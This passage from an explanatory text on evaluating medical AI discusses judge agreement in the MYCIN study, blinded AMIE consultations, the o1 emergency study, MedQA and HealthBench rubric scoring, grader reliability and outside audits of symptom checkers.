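(0.591 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.18

Perfect agreement would give 1, and pure chance 0. At 0.18, one specialist's verdict is a poor guide to what another will decide.

When judges disagree this much, scores bunch in the middle. A treatment that specialists are split on gets about four votes out of eight whoever prescribes it, and 53 of the 100 prescriptions got between three and five. This can hide a real difference between two prescribers, and a small difference may depend on which eight specialists agreed to take part. The ratings therefore support the claim that MYCIN's advice was about as acceptable as the faculty's, but not the claim that it was better. Its lead of 28 ratings over the student is much harder to attribute to the choice of judges.

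Averaging the ratings of more judges gives a more reliable score. By a standard formula for averaged ratings, if single judges agree at 0.18, the average of eight has a reliability of (8 × 0.18) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.18), or 0.64. With three judges, it would be only 0.40. So the MYCIN team got useful scores from judges who agreed very little with one another, but they needed a large panel.

Letsinger looked for a correctable cause of the judges' disagreement. A few odd cases or prescribers did not explain it, and neither did differences in how strict the judges were. He found only slight signs of rival schools of thought. Yu and colleagues thought the judges would have agreed more on routine cases. That is likely, but the student would probably also have done better on those cases, and the test would have been worse at distinguishing good prescribers from bad ones.

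The judges' own treatments gave another benchmark. Where a judge had chosen the same treatment as one of the ten prescribers, Letsinger could see how many of the other judges accepted it. By this count the judges scored 69.9% on average, and four of the eight scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN. The judges may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own. Even so, whether MYCIN equalled the experts depends on which experts are meant. And if leading specialists approve of each other's treatment only 70% of the time, the team's original target of 90% was unrealistic.

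### Counting missed infections separately

A judge might rate a prescription unacceptable because it contained one antibiotic where the judge preferred two, or because it would leave a patient's tuberculosis untreated. Both lower the score by the same amount, so Yu and colleagues also counted the cases in which a treatment would not have worked against the infection the patient turned out to have.

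There were seven such failures. Five involved tuberculous meningitis, for which the prescriber chose ordinary antibiotics or no drug. One prescriber gave nothing for meningococcal meningitis, and another gave too little of a single drug for a fungal infection.

This count relies on laboratory findings, so the judges' disagreements do not affect it. It ranks the doctors differently from the approval ratings. The two faculty members with the highest ratings each missed an infection, while the one with the lowest rating missed none.

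The count would also be misleading by itself, because a doctor who gives every patient several powerful antibiotics will rarely miss an infection. The county hospital's doctors missed none, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can have toxic effects and allow new infections. MYCIN also missed none, with fewer drugs. But even a program that misses one treatable infection in five has about an 11% chance of missing none in ten cases, so MYCIN's record is weak evidence that it was safe.

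### Consultations with actors

It is easy to hide whether a doctor or a program wrote a prescription, because a prescription is only a few drug names and doses. This is harder with LLMs, which produce whole conversations. The company Babylon compared its symptom checker with doctors under blinded conditions before LLMs came into use, but the largest series of such studies is on AMIE, Google's experimental medical LLM.

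Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, adapted a medical school examination in which students interview actors who play patients. For each of 159 invented patients, an actor had two text chats in random order, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care doctors. Nobody told the actors which was which, and AMIE and the doctors were instructed not to reveal whether they were human. AMIE and the doctor then each submitted a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan for the patient. Three specialists in the relevant field rated both consultations without knowing which was AMIE's.

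The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26. AMIE's first diagnosis was also correct more often. To find out why, the researchers gave AMIE the doctors' chats and asked it for a diagnosis. Another model graded these diagnoses and found them about as accurate as the ones AMIE made from its own chats, and more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE was apparently better than the doctors at interpreting information, but no better at getting it from patients.

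AMIE's replies were more structured and much longer than the doctors', which may well have revealed their source to the judges. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this style could have made the replies seem to have taken more time. They do not report checking whether the judges could tell the difference. Even a judge who suspects nothing may rate a long, orderly reply higher for empathy, though this is arguably fair because real patients would read the same reply. Style is less of a problem for the diagnostic scores, because the specialists compared each list of diagnoses with a known answer.

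The doctors had between 3 and 25 years of experience, but all of them worked in primary care. Specialists took part only as judges, and there were no students, so the study lacks the wide range of skill that made MYCIN's score easy to interpret. The doctors also consulted by live text chat, which they were not used to and had practised in only two pilot sessions. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) widened the range a little by comparing a restricted version of AMIE with primary care doctors who had less than five years' experience, and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

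Tu and colleagues combined each set of three ratings by median or majority vote, and put the figures on agreement between specialists in a supplement. A majority vote counts a two-to-one verdict the same as a unanimous one, so the main results don't show how divided the specialists were. The large number of cases partly makes up for this, since individual judges' quirks matter less over 159 patients than over ten. AMIE's lead was also consistent across many measures. These results are good evidence that the judges preferred AMIE's text-chat consultations, but weaker evidence that AMIE is the better clinician.

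Google's researchers have kept the blinded chat format for harder tasks. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors could upload images such as skin photographs and ECGs. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases, each spanning several visits. AMIE also talked to real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

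### A voice that judges can recognise

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) tested a version of AMIE that sees and hears the patient. Fifteen actors played 100 patients in video calls with AMIE or with one of ten primary care doctors. A panel of 20 other primary care doctors then scored the recordings against a 20-point checklist written for each case. AMIE earned 83% of the points, and the ten doctors earned 68%.

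AMIE has no face, so the researchers asked the doctors to turn their cameras off to make the calls look alike. But AMIE's synthetic voice still sounded different from a human one, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that complete blinding was difficult. They cite an experiment by Reis and colleagues in which people who believed they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well. If the actors recognised the voice and did the same, AMIE's task would have been harder. Any bias among the judges could have favoured either AMIE or the doctors.

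Passing the doctors' speech through the same synthetic voice as AMIE's would have disguised AMIE better, but it would also have made the consultation even less like an ordinary one. Turning off the cameras had already deprived the doctors of facial expressions and eye contact, which help to build trust. The actors still rated the doctors slightly higher than AMIE for rapport, though the difference could be due to chance.

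The biggest differences were in physical examination. Judges gave AMIE 72% for guiding patients through one, compared with 39% for the doctors, who mostly asked questions instead. The extra examination may not have helped. A text-only version of AMIE, which could not see the patients, reached the right diagnosis about as often as the video version. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%, but when the top three diagnoses counted, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

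These doctors had worked for 4.5 years on average since finishing training, so they were less experienced than the doctors whose chats were compared with AMIE's. The main results also don't include a figure for how often the judges agreed.

### Emergency diagnoses in a common format

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the final version of their emergency department study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in April 2026. It covers 76 patients, three fewer than the earlier version, and no score changed by more than about three percentage points. OpenAI's o1 still scored higher than both physicians at all three stages, with its largest lead at triage.

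In the earlier version, the researchers explain how they disguised the answers. Software extracted the diagnoses from each written answer, another LLM spelled out the abbreviations, and each list was limited to five entries. An emergency physician compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals and found one error, where a list of diagnoses had become a list of tests.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked the two judges to guess whether each list came from a person or a model. One judge answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. The researchers conclude that the blinding worked, which is mostly fair. But if both percentages are shares of all the lists, about 93% of the first judge's guesses were right (15.2 out of 16.4). A small share of the lists evidently still had a recognisable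 style, but the study is much better protected against bias than the AMIE studies.

The comparison's weak point is the narrow range of human skill it covers. Both physicians were attendings in internal medicine, so it includes no emergency specialist and no trainee. At admission, one physician had a correct or very close diagnosis for seven more patients than the other, while o1 was ahead of the better one by only two. A different pair of doctors could easily have changed that result. At triage, o1's lead of nine patients is more convincing.

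Brodeur and colleagues did report agreement between the judges, who gave the same score, on a scale from 0 to 5, to 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51. Although 54% is lower than the MYCIN judges' 59%, it represents better agreement, because two people are less likely to agree by chance on a longer scale. The kappa probably counts near misses as partial agreement, since exact agreement of 54% on six levels could not otherwise produce a value as high as 0.51. It is therefore not directly comparable with MYCIN's 0.18.

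Kappa can also understate how well judges agree. In another experiment, two physicians agreed on 87% of o1-preview's plans for further tests, but kappa was only 0.26. They had given nearly all the plans the top mark, so chance alone would have produced high agreement. MYCIN's judges accepted about half of the prescriptions, so this effect does not explain their low kappa.

In the emergency study, the judges also set the reference standard. They read each patient's full record, including later visits, and settled on a final diagnosis before grading the lists. If both had missed a disease, they would have marked a list wrong for naming it. An independent panel could have set the diagnoses instead. The MYCIN judges also set their own standard, but there were eight of them, and the team had the count of missed infections as a check.

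### Where the comparison was not blind

The emergency study is one of six experiments that Brodeur and colleagues report, and the most quoted result comes from another. On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, and doctors using conventional resources scored 34%. Two physicians graded only o1-preview's answers, and the researchers compared these grades with those the doctors had received in an earlier trial. Blinding therefore could not have worked as it did for the emergency cases. The MYCIN team had stopped having graders assess only the program's answers after its bacteremia studies.

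A critic who writes as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking also rewarded long answers. One question, on unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 possible items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. In a separate experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who had Crohn's disease, and the judges still rated the plan "helpful". Yu and colleagues avoided this weakness by asking specialists to judge whole prescriptions, so that a judge could reject a treatment for containing too much. The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where every list had at most five entries.

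Another of the experiments suggests that results depend heavily on what the judges score. On teaching cases, two physicians marked how well each answer documented its reasoning. They gave o1-preview full marks for 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. The researchers also checked each answer for the diagnoses that were too dangerous to miss, much as the MYCIN team had counted missed infections. The model's answers included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly higher than the figure for attending physicians or residents, so its better marks for reasoning don't show that it was safer.

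Outside experts disagreed about how much can be concluded from the emergency result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation methods exemplary. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, because the model and the doctors had only written second opinions from the records. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study included no analysis of which patients the model failed. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those who do not speak English, and an average over 76 patients at one hospital would not show this.

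### Scoring against the spread of opinion

If experts disagree, a program's score depends on which expert supplies the answer. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the program's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. For the study, seven resident physicians and several LLMs read 360 medical conversations and gave three diagnoses for each.

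Their measure of recall starts with pairs. For a program and one expert, it is the share of conversations in which at least one diagnosis appears on both lists. They calculate this for the program with every expert, and for every pair of experts, and then divide:

average agreement between the program and each expert ÷ average agreement between pairs of experts

A value above 1 means the program agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.92. A second measure, precision, is the share of possible pairings between two lists that are matches, so it penalises lists padded with unlikely diagnoses.

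MYCIN's results allow a rough version of this calculation. The judges accepted 65% of its prescriptions and 69.9% of each other's, a ratio of 0.93. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, a ratio of 0.79, and the student scored 30%, a ratio of 0.43. The 69.9% comes from Letsinger's reanalysis, in which the ten prescribers also scored somewhat higher on average than in the original table. MYCIN's true ratio may therefore be closer to 1. These ratios are easier to interpret than the 65% alone because they show how near MYCIN came to a level that leading specialists could reach.

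Kopanichuk and colleagues also offer a more lenient score, which divides the program's best agreement with any expert by the worst agreement between any two experts. They suggest that a program scoring above 1 belongs among the experts, but this threshold is too generous. If pairs of experts agree 40% to 70% of the time, and a program agrees with individual experts 30% to 45% of the time, the lenient score is 45 ÷ 40, or 1.13, even though the program agrees with most experts less than they agree with each other. A setting called hardness, from 0 to 1, lets the tester choose a point between the lenient score and the average one.

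The average version is fairer, but a score above 1 still does not show that a program is better than the experts. If each expert gives the standard answer in 80% of cases and an answer no other expert gives in the rest, two experts agree in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). A program that always gives the standard answer agrees with each expert in 80% of cases, so it scores 80 ÷ 64, or 1.25, even if the standard answer is sometimes wrong. If most experts overlook tuberculosis in a patient, a program that also overlooks it scores higher than one that notices it.

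The remedy is to also count correct diagnoses when the answer is known. In half of the 360 conversations, two experts role-played, and the one playing the patient knew the intended disease. Kopanichuk and colleagues could therefore have reported how often the LLMs and the seven physicians named that disease.

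## Exam questions and machine-graded benchmarks

Expert panels like the MYCIN team's are slow and can rate only a few cases, whereas a computer can grade multiple-choice answers against a key. Exam questions were little used in the expert-system era because someone would have had to translate each one into the program's vocabulary, and most would have fallen outside its field. Babylon publicised an exam result for its symptom checker, but exams became the standard test only with LLMs, which can read questions on any subject.

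### From a pass mark to near-perfect scores

The best-known set of exam questions is MedQA, which Jin and colleagues published in 2021. The best program they tried got about 37% of the English questions right. Google's Med-PaLM reached about 67% at the end of 2022, above the US licensing exam's usual pass mark of roughly 60%. Leading models now routinely get near-perfect scores, as Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues report in *MTDiag* (2026).

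When models score near the top of the scale, the test can no longer separate them. Suppose one model gets 96% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 97%. Chance alone could shift that difference by about 1.6 points either way. The lead is ten questions, and if the answer key is wrong or debatable for even 2% of the set, that affects twenty. Models with similar scores can also differ in ways that matter. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, o3-mini beat DeepSeek-R1 on the original MedQA questions, but DeepSeek-R1 did better once the right answers were removed.

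Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that researchers should stop using licensing exams as benchmarks, because a high score is poor evidence that a model can do clinical work. Exams make more sense for people, who have also spent years on the wards under supervision by the time they pass. The lack of real patient data extended beyond MedQA. A systematic review in *JAMA* found that only about 5% of studies testing LLMs in health care had used such data.

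Exam questions also supply everything needed to answer them, so they don't test whether a model asks the patient the right questions. Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. One model asks about scalp tenderness, pain on chewing and changes in vision, and finds giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Another asks about stress, screen time and hydration, and diagnoses a tension headache. An exam question would have mentioned the painful jaw, and both models might have got it right. Chouayfati and colleagues also cite a review of 39 benchmarks, in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions but about 45% on tasks closer to practice. The two kinds of test differ in difficulty and marking, so doctors would probably show some of that drop too.

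### How far word counts go

*Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how many exam questions a program could answer without any reasoning. The test used 719 MedQA questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis from five options. GPT-4o picked out five clinical phrases from each question, and a simple program counted how often each phrase appeared near each candidate diagnosis in a huge collection of text. The program used Bayes' theorem to combine the counts, treating the phrases as independent clues, much as de Dombal's program had done with symptoms in the 1970s.

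In one question, a 35-year-old woman has double vision, a drooping eyelid and trouble climbing stairs. "Double vision" appears near the muscle disease polymyositis 225 times in 58,044 mentions of the disease (0.4%), and near Guillain-Barré syndrome 815 times in 88,262 (0.9%). After combining all five phrases, the program correctly chose myasthenia gravis. It did so without the strongest clue, that her symptoms get worse with exercise and disappear with rest, which was not among the five phrases.

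| Method | Questions right (of 719) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% |
| Word counts in the text that OLMo learned from | 46.7% |
| OLMo, a small LLM | 44.1% |
| Word counts in a reconstruction of LLaMA's training text | 44.5% |
| LLaMA 65B, an older LLM | 47.0% |

OLMo was evidently doing something other than counting words, though no more successfully. It and the word counts were both right on 24.8% of the questions, when two unrelated methods with their scores would both be right on 20.6%. The results therefore don't show that LLMs merely count words. Neither LLM was close to the best available when Jia and colleagues tested them, and word counts cannot explain the near-perfect scores of current models. The baseline is still useful because it shows how high a score word counts alone can reach, which is about 47% on these questions. A model that scores 50% has hardly done better, and only the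 part of its score above that baseline needs another explanation.

Jia and colleagues also cite an experiment by Griot and colleagues, who invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote exam questions about it. LLMs got 64% right and physicians 27%. Since the organ doesn't exist, the models must have used hints in the wording of the questions and options.

### How HealthBench marks an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as an alternative to exams. Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a message from a patient or clinician, and the model has to write the reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations are synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty and sorted them into seven themes, such as emergencies and handling uncertainty.

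The project's 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote a rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, as TechRound reports, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. A grader model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. The score is the total for the criteria met, including penalties, divided by the highest possible total.

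Suppose the husband in the earlier example asks whether his wife's fever and terrible headache could be flu. One reply explains in plain words that it could be flu or meningitis, tells him to check whether she can bend her neck, and suggests going to hospital if she is no better by morning. The other just tells him to call an ambulance now. With an invented rubric, the marking would go like this:

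| Criterion | Points | Longer reply | Shorter reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency help at once | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Mentions meningitis | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| Asks about her neck | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Uses words a layperson understands | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Total (of a possible 25) | | 6 (24%) | 14 (56%) |

Without the negative criterion, the longer reply would have scored 15 of 25, or 60%, and beaten the shorter reply, which might save her life. The shorter reply could reach 100% by adding two sentences, one about meningitis and one about her neck. Those sentences might help the husband, but a model that mentions everything will also meet some criteria by chance, and he then has to search a page of text for the advice to call an ambulance.

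### Whether the grader agrees with doctors

OpenAI had doctors apply some of the criteria to check GPT-4.1's marking. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the results, which included 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors. Usually two doctors judged whether a given reply met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score measures how well a grader identifies that verdict, counting both false alarms and misses. Simple percentage agreement would be misleading because the doctors chose "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always chose "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so it agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

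That is a modest standard. If we treat each case as a pair of verdicts, the doctors' kappa is roughly 0.36. This is twice the 0.18 of MYCIN's judges, probably because it is easier to agree on one written criterion than on a whole prescription, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of it came from some doctors being stricter than others. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. If that is right, clearer test conversations could reduce the disagreement somewhat. The doctors split more often on emergency referrals (26%), where a wrong mark matters most, than on whether a reply was suitably cautious (19%).

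The check also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, not the thousands that doctors wrote for individual conversations. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 on the same check, compared with 0.672 for the doctors. But Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria specific to one conversation. Two graders can therefore both pass the check and still give different scores, and no fixed correction removes the difference because it varies with the type of criterion.

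Grading with a rubric seems to work better than letting a model judge freely. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a grader with a rubric correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a model grading without one. Only two physicians took part, and 0.54 is far from close agreement.

### Scores in 2026

OpenAI now reports scores adjusted for length, since longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench, a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters over 2,000, and a shorter one gains at the same rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives these adjusted scores, out of 100:

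| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 54.0 |

HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. Scores on Consensus, like those on MedQA, have little room left to rise. In 2025, OpenAI reported 88.7 for the older GPT-4o and 95.7 for GPT-5 with reasoning. The models still have plenty of room to improve on the full benchmark, but most of that room depends on criteria that a second physician did not validate. Some of the missing points may therefore reflect one doctor's preferences rather than bad advice.

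HealthBench's main score is also hard to compare over time, because the length of replies and the time spent reasoning both affect it. Before any adjustment, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2 in 2025 and the August 2026 model scored 52.1, but this drop doesn't mean that models have got worse. A HealthBench score is of little use unless the settings are reported with it.

Average scores also hide unreliable answers, which matters because a patient usually sees only one reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that HealthBench scores drop by about a third when models are graded on the worst of several replies to the same message.

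HealthBench Professional, from 2026, covers clinicians' requests for help with patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI had physicians answer requests in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The physicians scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. About a third of the cases came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have counted against the models. But OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and busy doctors tend to answer briefly, which loses points on a rubric.

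Doctors' scores depend on how they work. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations that include images, doctors who took time over their answers scored higher than both the best LLM and the replies patients originally received online. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians, rather than a grader model, rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The announcement does not mention blinding.

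### Errors that no criterion mentions

Suppose a third reply to the husband meets every positive criterion but also tells him to give his wife ten times the safe dose of paracetamol while they wait. The rubric has no criterion about doses, so the reply scores 100%.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often a grader misses an error in an answer. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. Another model then planted one error in a copy of each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study, and left the rest unchanged. The usual grader marked both versions. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie.

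Each benchmark's result is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher than the version with the error, with a tie counting as half. A rubric would get 1 if the error always lowered the score and 0.5 if it never changed the score. HealthBench got 0.599. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because it averages about two criteria per question, while the HealthBench sample averaged more than 11.

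Some of the ties may be fair. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two clinicians for each pair, and in about a fifth of the reviews they judged that the error would not change diagnosis or treatment. But wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, which the clinicians agreed were serious, were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often. Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues used two other graders on part of the HealthBench set. The main limit is therefore what the rubric covers, much as INTERNIST-1 was limited by the diseases it had profiles for.

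Adding a criterion for each type of error helped, but only because the researchers knew which errors they had planted. With a criterion on invented evidence, the grader caught 91% of the fakes, but it also often marked real studies as fake, especially ones published after its training. Farrow and colleagues also had a model check each claim against search results, using pairs that had tied under the rubric. The model flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody has checked how many of those claims were wrong. At that rate, a clinician would still have to read most of the answers.

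### What the grader shares with the model

GPT-4.1 and the OpenAI models it grades come from the same company and were probably trained on much of the same text. If both have learned an outdated dose, the grader will accept it whenever the criterion asks only for "accurate advice". A criterion that gives the correct dose removes most of that risk, because the grader only has to compare two numbers. Consistent with this, Farrow and colleagues found that criteria written for one question separated good answers from damaged ones better than general criteria did (0.61 against 0.54).

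Using several graders is only a partial remedy, because models from different companies may share the same mistakes. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics increased model judges' agreement with one another but not with people. Agreement between doctors and models from other companies is more reassuring. In *MedRealMM*, Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi marked answers by Claude, and each agreed with the physicians about as well as with the other models. A direct test for favouritism would have every company's model mark every company's answers, to see whether any grader scores its own company's answers unusually high.

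### Who wrote the rubric

A rubric also reflects its writers' assumptions about medicine. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and compared the adapted rubrics with plain translations. In one chest pain case, Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The translated rubric, which came from a Brazilian case, required Brazilian emergency numbers, and the reply also lost points for not telling the patient to take aspirin. It scored 51% on this rubric and 84% on the adapted one. None of the 54 replies from 18 models met the translated criterion on calling for help, while 48 met the Japanese version.

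The overall ranking of the models changed much less, with about 14 of the 153 possible pairs swapping places. So a badly fitting rubric can still be a fair guide to which model is better, even if it is a very poor guide to whether a particular answer is safe. That may be enough for a hospital choosing between two models, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to use a model at all.

More than a third of the faults that Hisada and colleagues corrected were in the original rubrics and had nothing to do with Japan. One rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions, and another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medicine. Even with unchanged criteria, the grader reversed 7.3% of its verdicts when it marked the same replies again.

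The adapted rubrics may have their own bias. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, and the specialists accepted its version of 81% of the criteria. Scores then rose most for the leading commercial models, by seven or eight points for GPT-6.1-Sol and two Claude models, while most open models' scores barely changed. The commercial models may know more about Japanese medicine, but criteria drafted by an LLM may also describe the kind of answer that leading LLMs tend to write.

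Physicians in a network of more than 260 have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for OpenAI. Their feedback both shapes how ChatGPT answers and becomes rubrics for testing it, so a rising score may show that the model has learned what these physicians like. Critics of the first MYCIN study objected to its Stanford judges on similar grounds. Developers can also train a model directly on rubric scores. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that this can make answers more complete but less accurate, as one would expect if the rubrics reward answers for what they mention and miss many errors.

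### The case for cheap tests, and wider ones

These tests are still worth keeping. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, while MYCIN's final study had only ten patients. A developer can also run HealthBench again after every change to a model, which no panel of specialists could do. OpenAI published the conversations and criteria, which let Farrow's and Hisada's groups find the faults. Ethan Goh, who led the trial on six unpublished cases, told Fierce Healthcare that many companies were already selling health applications without robust evaluation, and that HealthBench "does help fill the gap somewhat".

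In the same article, Nigam Shah of Stanford called HealthBench complementary to MedHELM, his group's suite of tests on clinical tasks, because HealthBench covers situations outside health systems. MedHELM uses a jury of models to mark open answers. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the jury agreed with clinicians at 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and that clinicians agreed with one another at 0.43. Buyers can also consult the *Healthcare & Medical Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that doesn't make the models. The index ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a score of 58.

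Some tasks can be graded without a grader model. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, which puts a model in a simulated records system and compares its actions with the correct ones. If the task is to order a potassium test, the order is either in the system or not. This method is as objective as an exam and closer to clinical work, but it suits only tasks with a definite right answer.

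In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati and colleagues return to real patients for some of their cases. Most are synthetic, but 68,346 come from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. A language model trained on real users' messages turns the facts into messages a patient might type. The researchers left out people who came by ambulance or were in severe pain, reasoning that they would not be typing to a chatbot. That is a reasonable assumption about the patients themselves, but this rule could exclude a woman with meningitis whose husband is typing for her.

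## Outside audits of symptom checkers and health chatbots

Benchmarks usually test a model without the instructions, filters and screens that are added in the product the public uses. In an outside audit, researchers with no ties to the maker use the product as any member of the public would. They enter a fixed set of case vignettes and compare the advice with an answer key. They don't need the maker's permission or help, but they often can't tell which version they are testing or how soon the maker will change it.

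### Twenty-three symptom checkers and 45 vignettes

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. Harvard Medical School believed this was the first audit of its kind. A third of the vignettes described emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung, a third described patients who needed a doctor but not urgently, such as those with an ear infection, and a third described people who could look after themselves at home, such as those with a cold.

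*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a 2026 proposal for reporting such studies, describes an audit in which two physicians separately rated the urgency of each case and then settled their disagreements. Someone else typed the cases into the symptom checkers. Most later audits have copied this procedure.

I.M. Matters (2015) reported that the symptom checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of cases and in their first 20 in 58%. Their triage advice was right 57% of the time, according to the limbic, a medical news site. It was right most often for emergencies (80%) and least often for cases suited to self-care (33%). Semigran and colleagues found that triage accuracy ranged from 33% to 78% across products, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

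In 2016 Harvard researchers and others compared these results with the answers of 234 physicians on the same vignettes. The physicians named the right diagnosis first 72% of the time, according to Healthcare Dive. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that they listed it among their top three 84% of the time, compared with 51% for the symptom checkers. It also reports that the gap was widest for severe and uncommon conditions. The comparison did not test how well doctors or programs get information from a patient, a weakness the company Babylon later tried to correct.

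Doctors may also be the wrong comparison for someone who has no doctor to ask. In an editorial on the audit, *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, Wyatt (2015) suggested that a symptom checker could help someone on a plane or an oil rig, or someone too shy to telephone. But Wyatt thought few doctors would want politicians to treat the programs as a cheap replacement for out-of-hours care.

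The answer key is a weak point of the design. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* describes a study in which an independent panel of physicians was given standard vignettes. Medical opinion varied considerably between groups of doctors. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, compared triage advice with national guidelines instead. Their answer key depends less on the views of two particular doctors, though someone still has to decide which guideline fits a case.

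### The same cases five years later

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues tested 22 symptom checkers on the 45 vignettes in 2020 and reported the results in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022). A research assistant with no clinical training entered the vignettes. Apps often ask for details that a short vignette lacks, so two physicians added likely ones beforehand, such as when a pain began and how bad it was.

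Median triage accuracy changed little between 2015 and 2020, from 59% to 56%, but the errors shifted toward under-triage. Among apps that could recommend self-care, the share of emergencies missed rose from 21% to 43%. The 2015 apps over-triaged 2.8 times as often as they under-triaged, but by 2020 the two errors were almost equally common. This shift made the apps less safe, and it could not be seen from overall accuracy alone.

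Some of this change may come from the choice of apps. The researchers could find only eight of the 15 triage apps from 2015, and they left out phone apps with few downloads or poor reviews. But in an audit of 36 symptom checkers by Hill and colleagues in the same year, the median app also did worse, recognising 62% of emergencies, compared with 86% in 2015.

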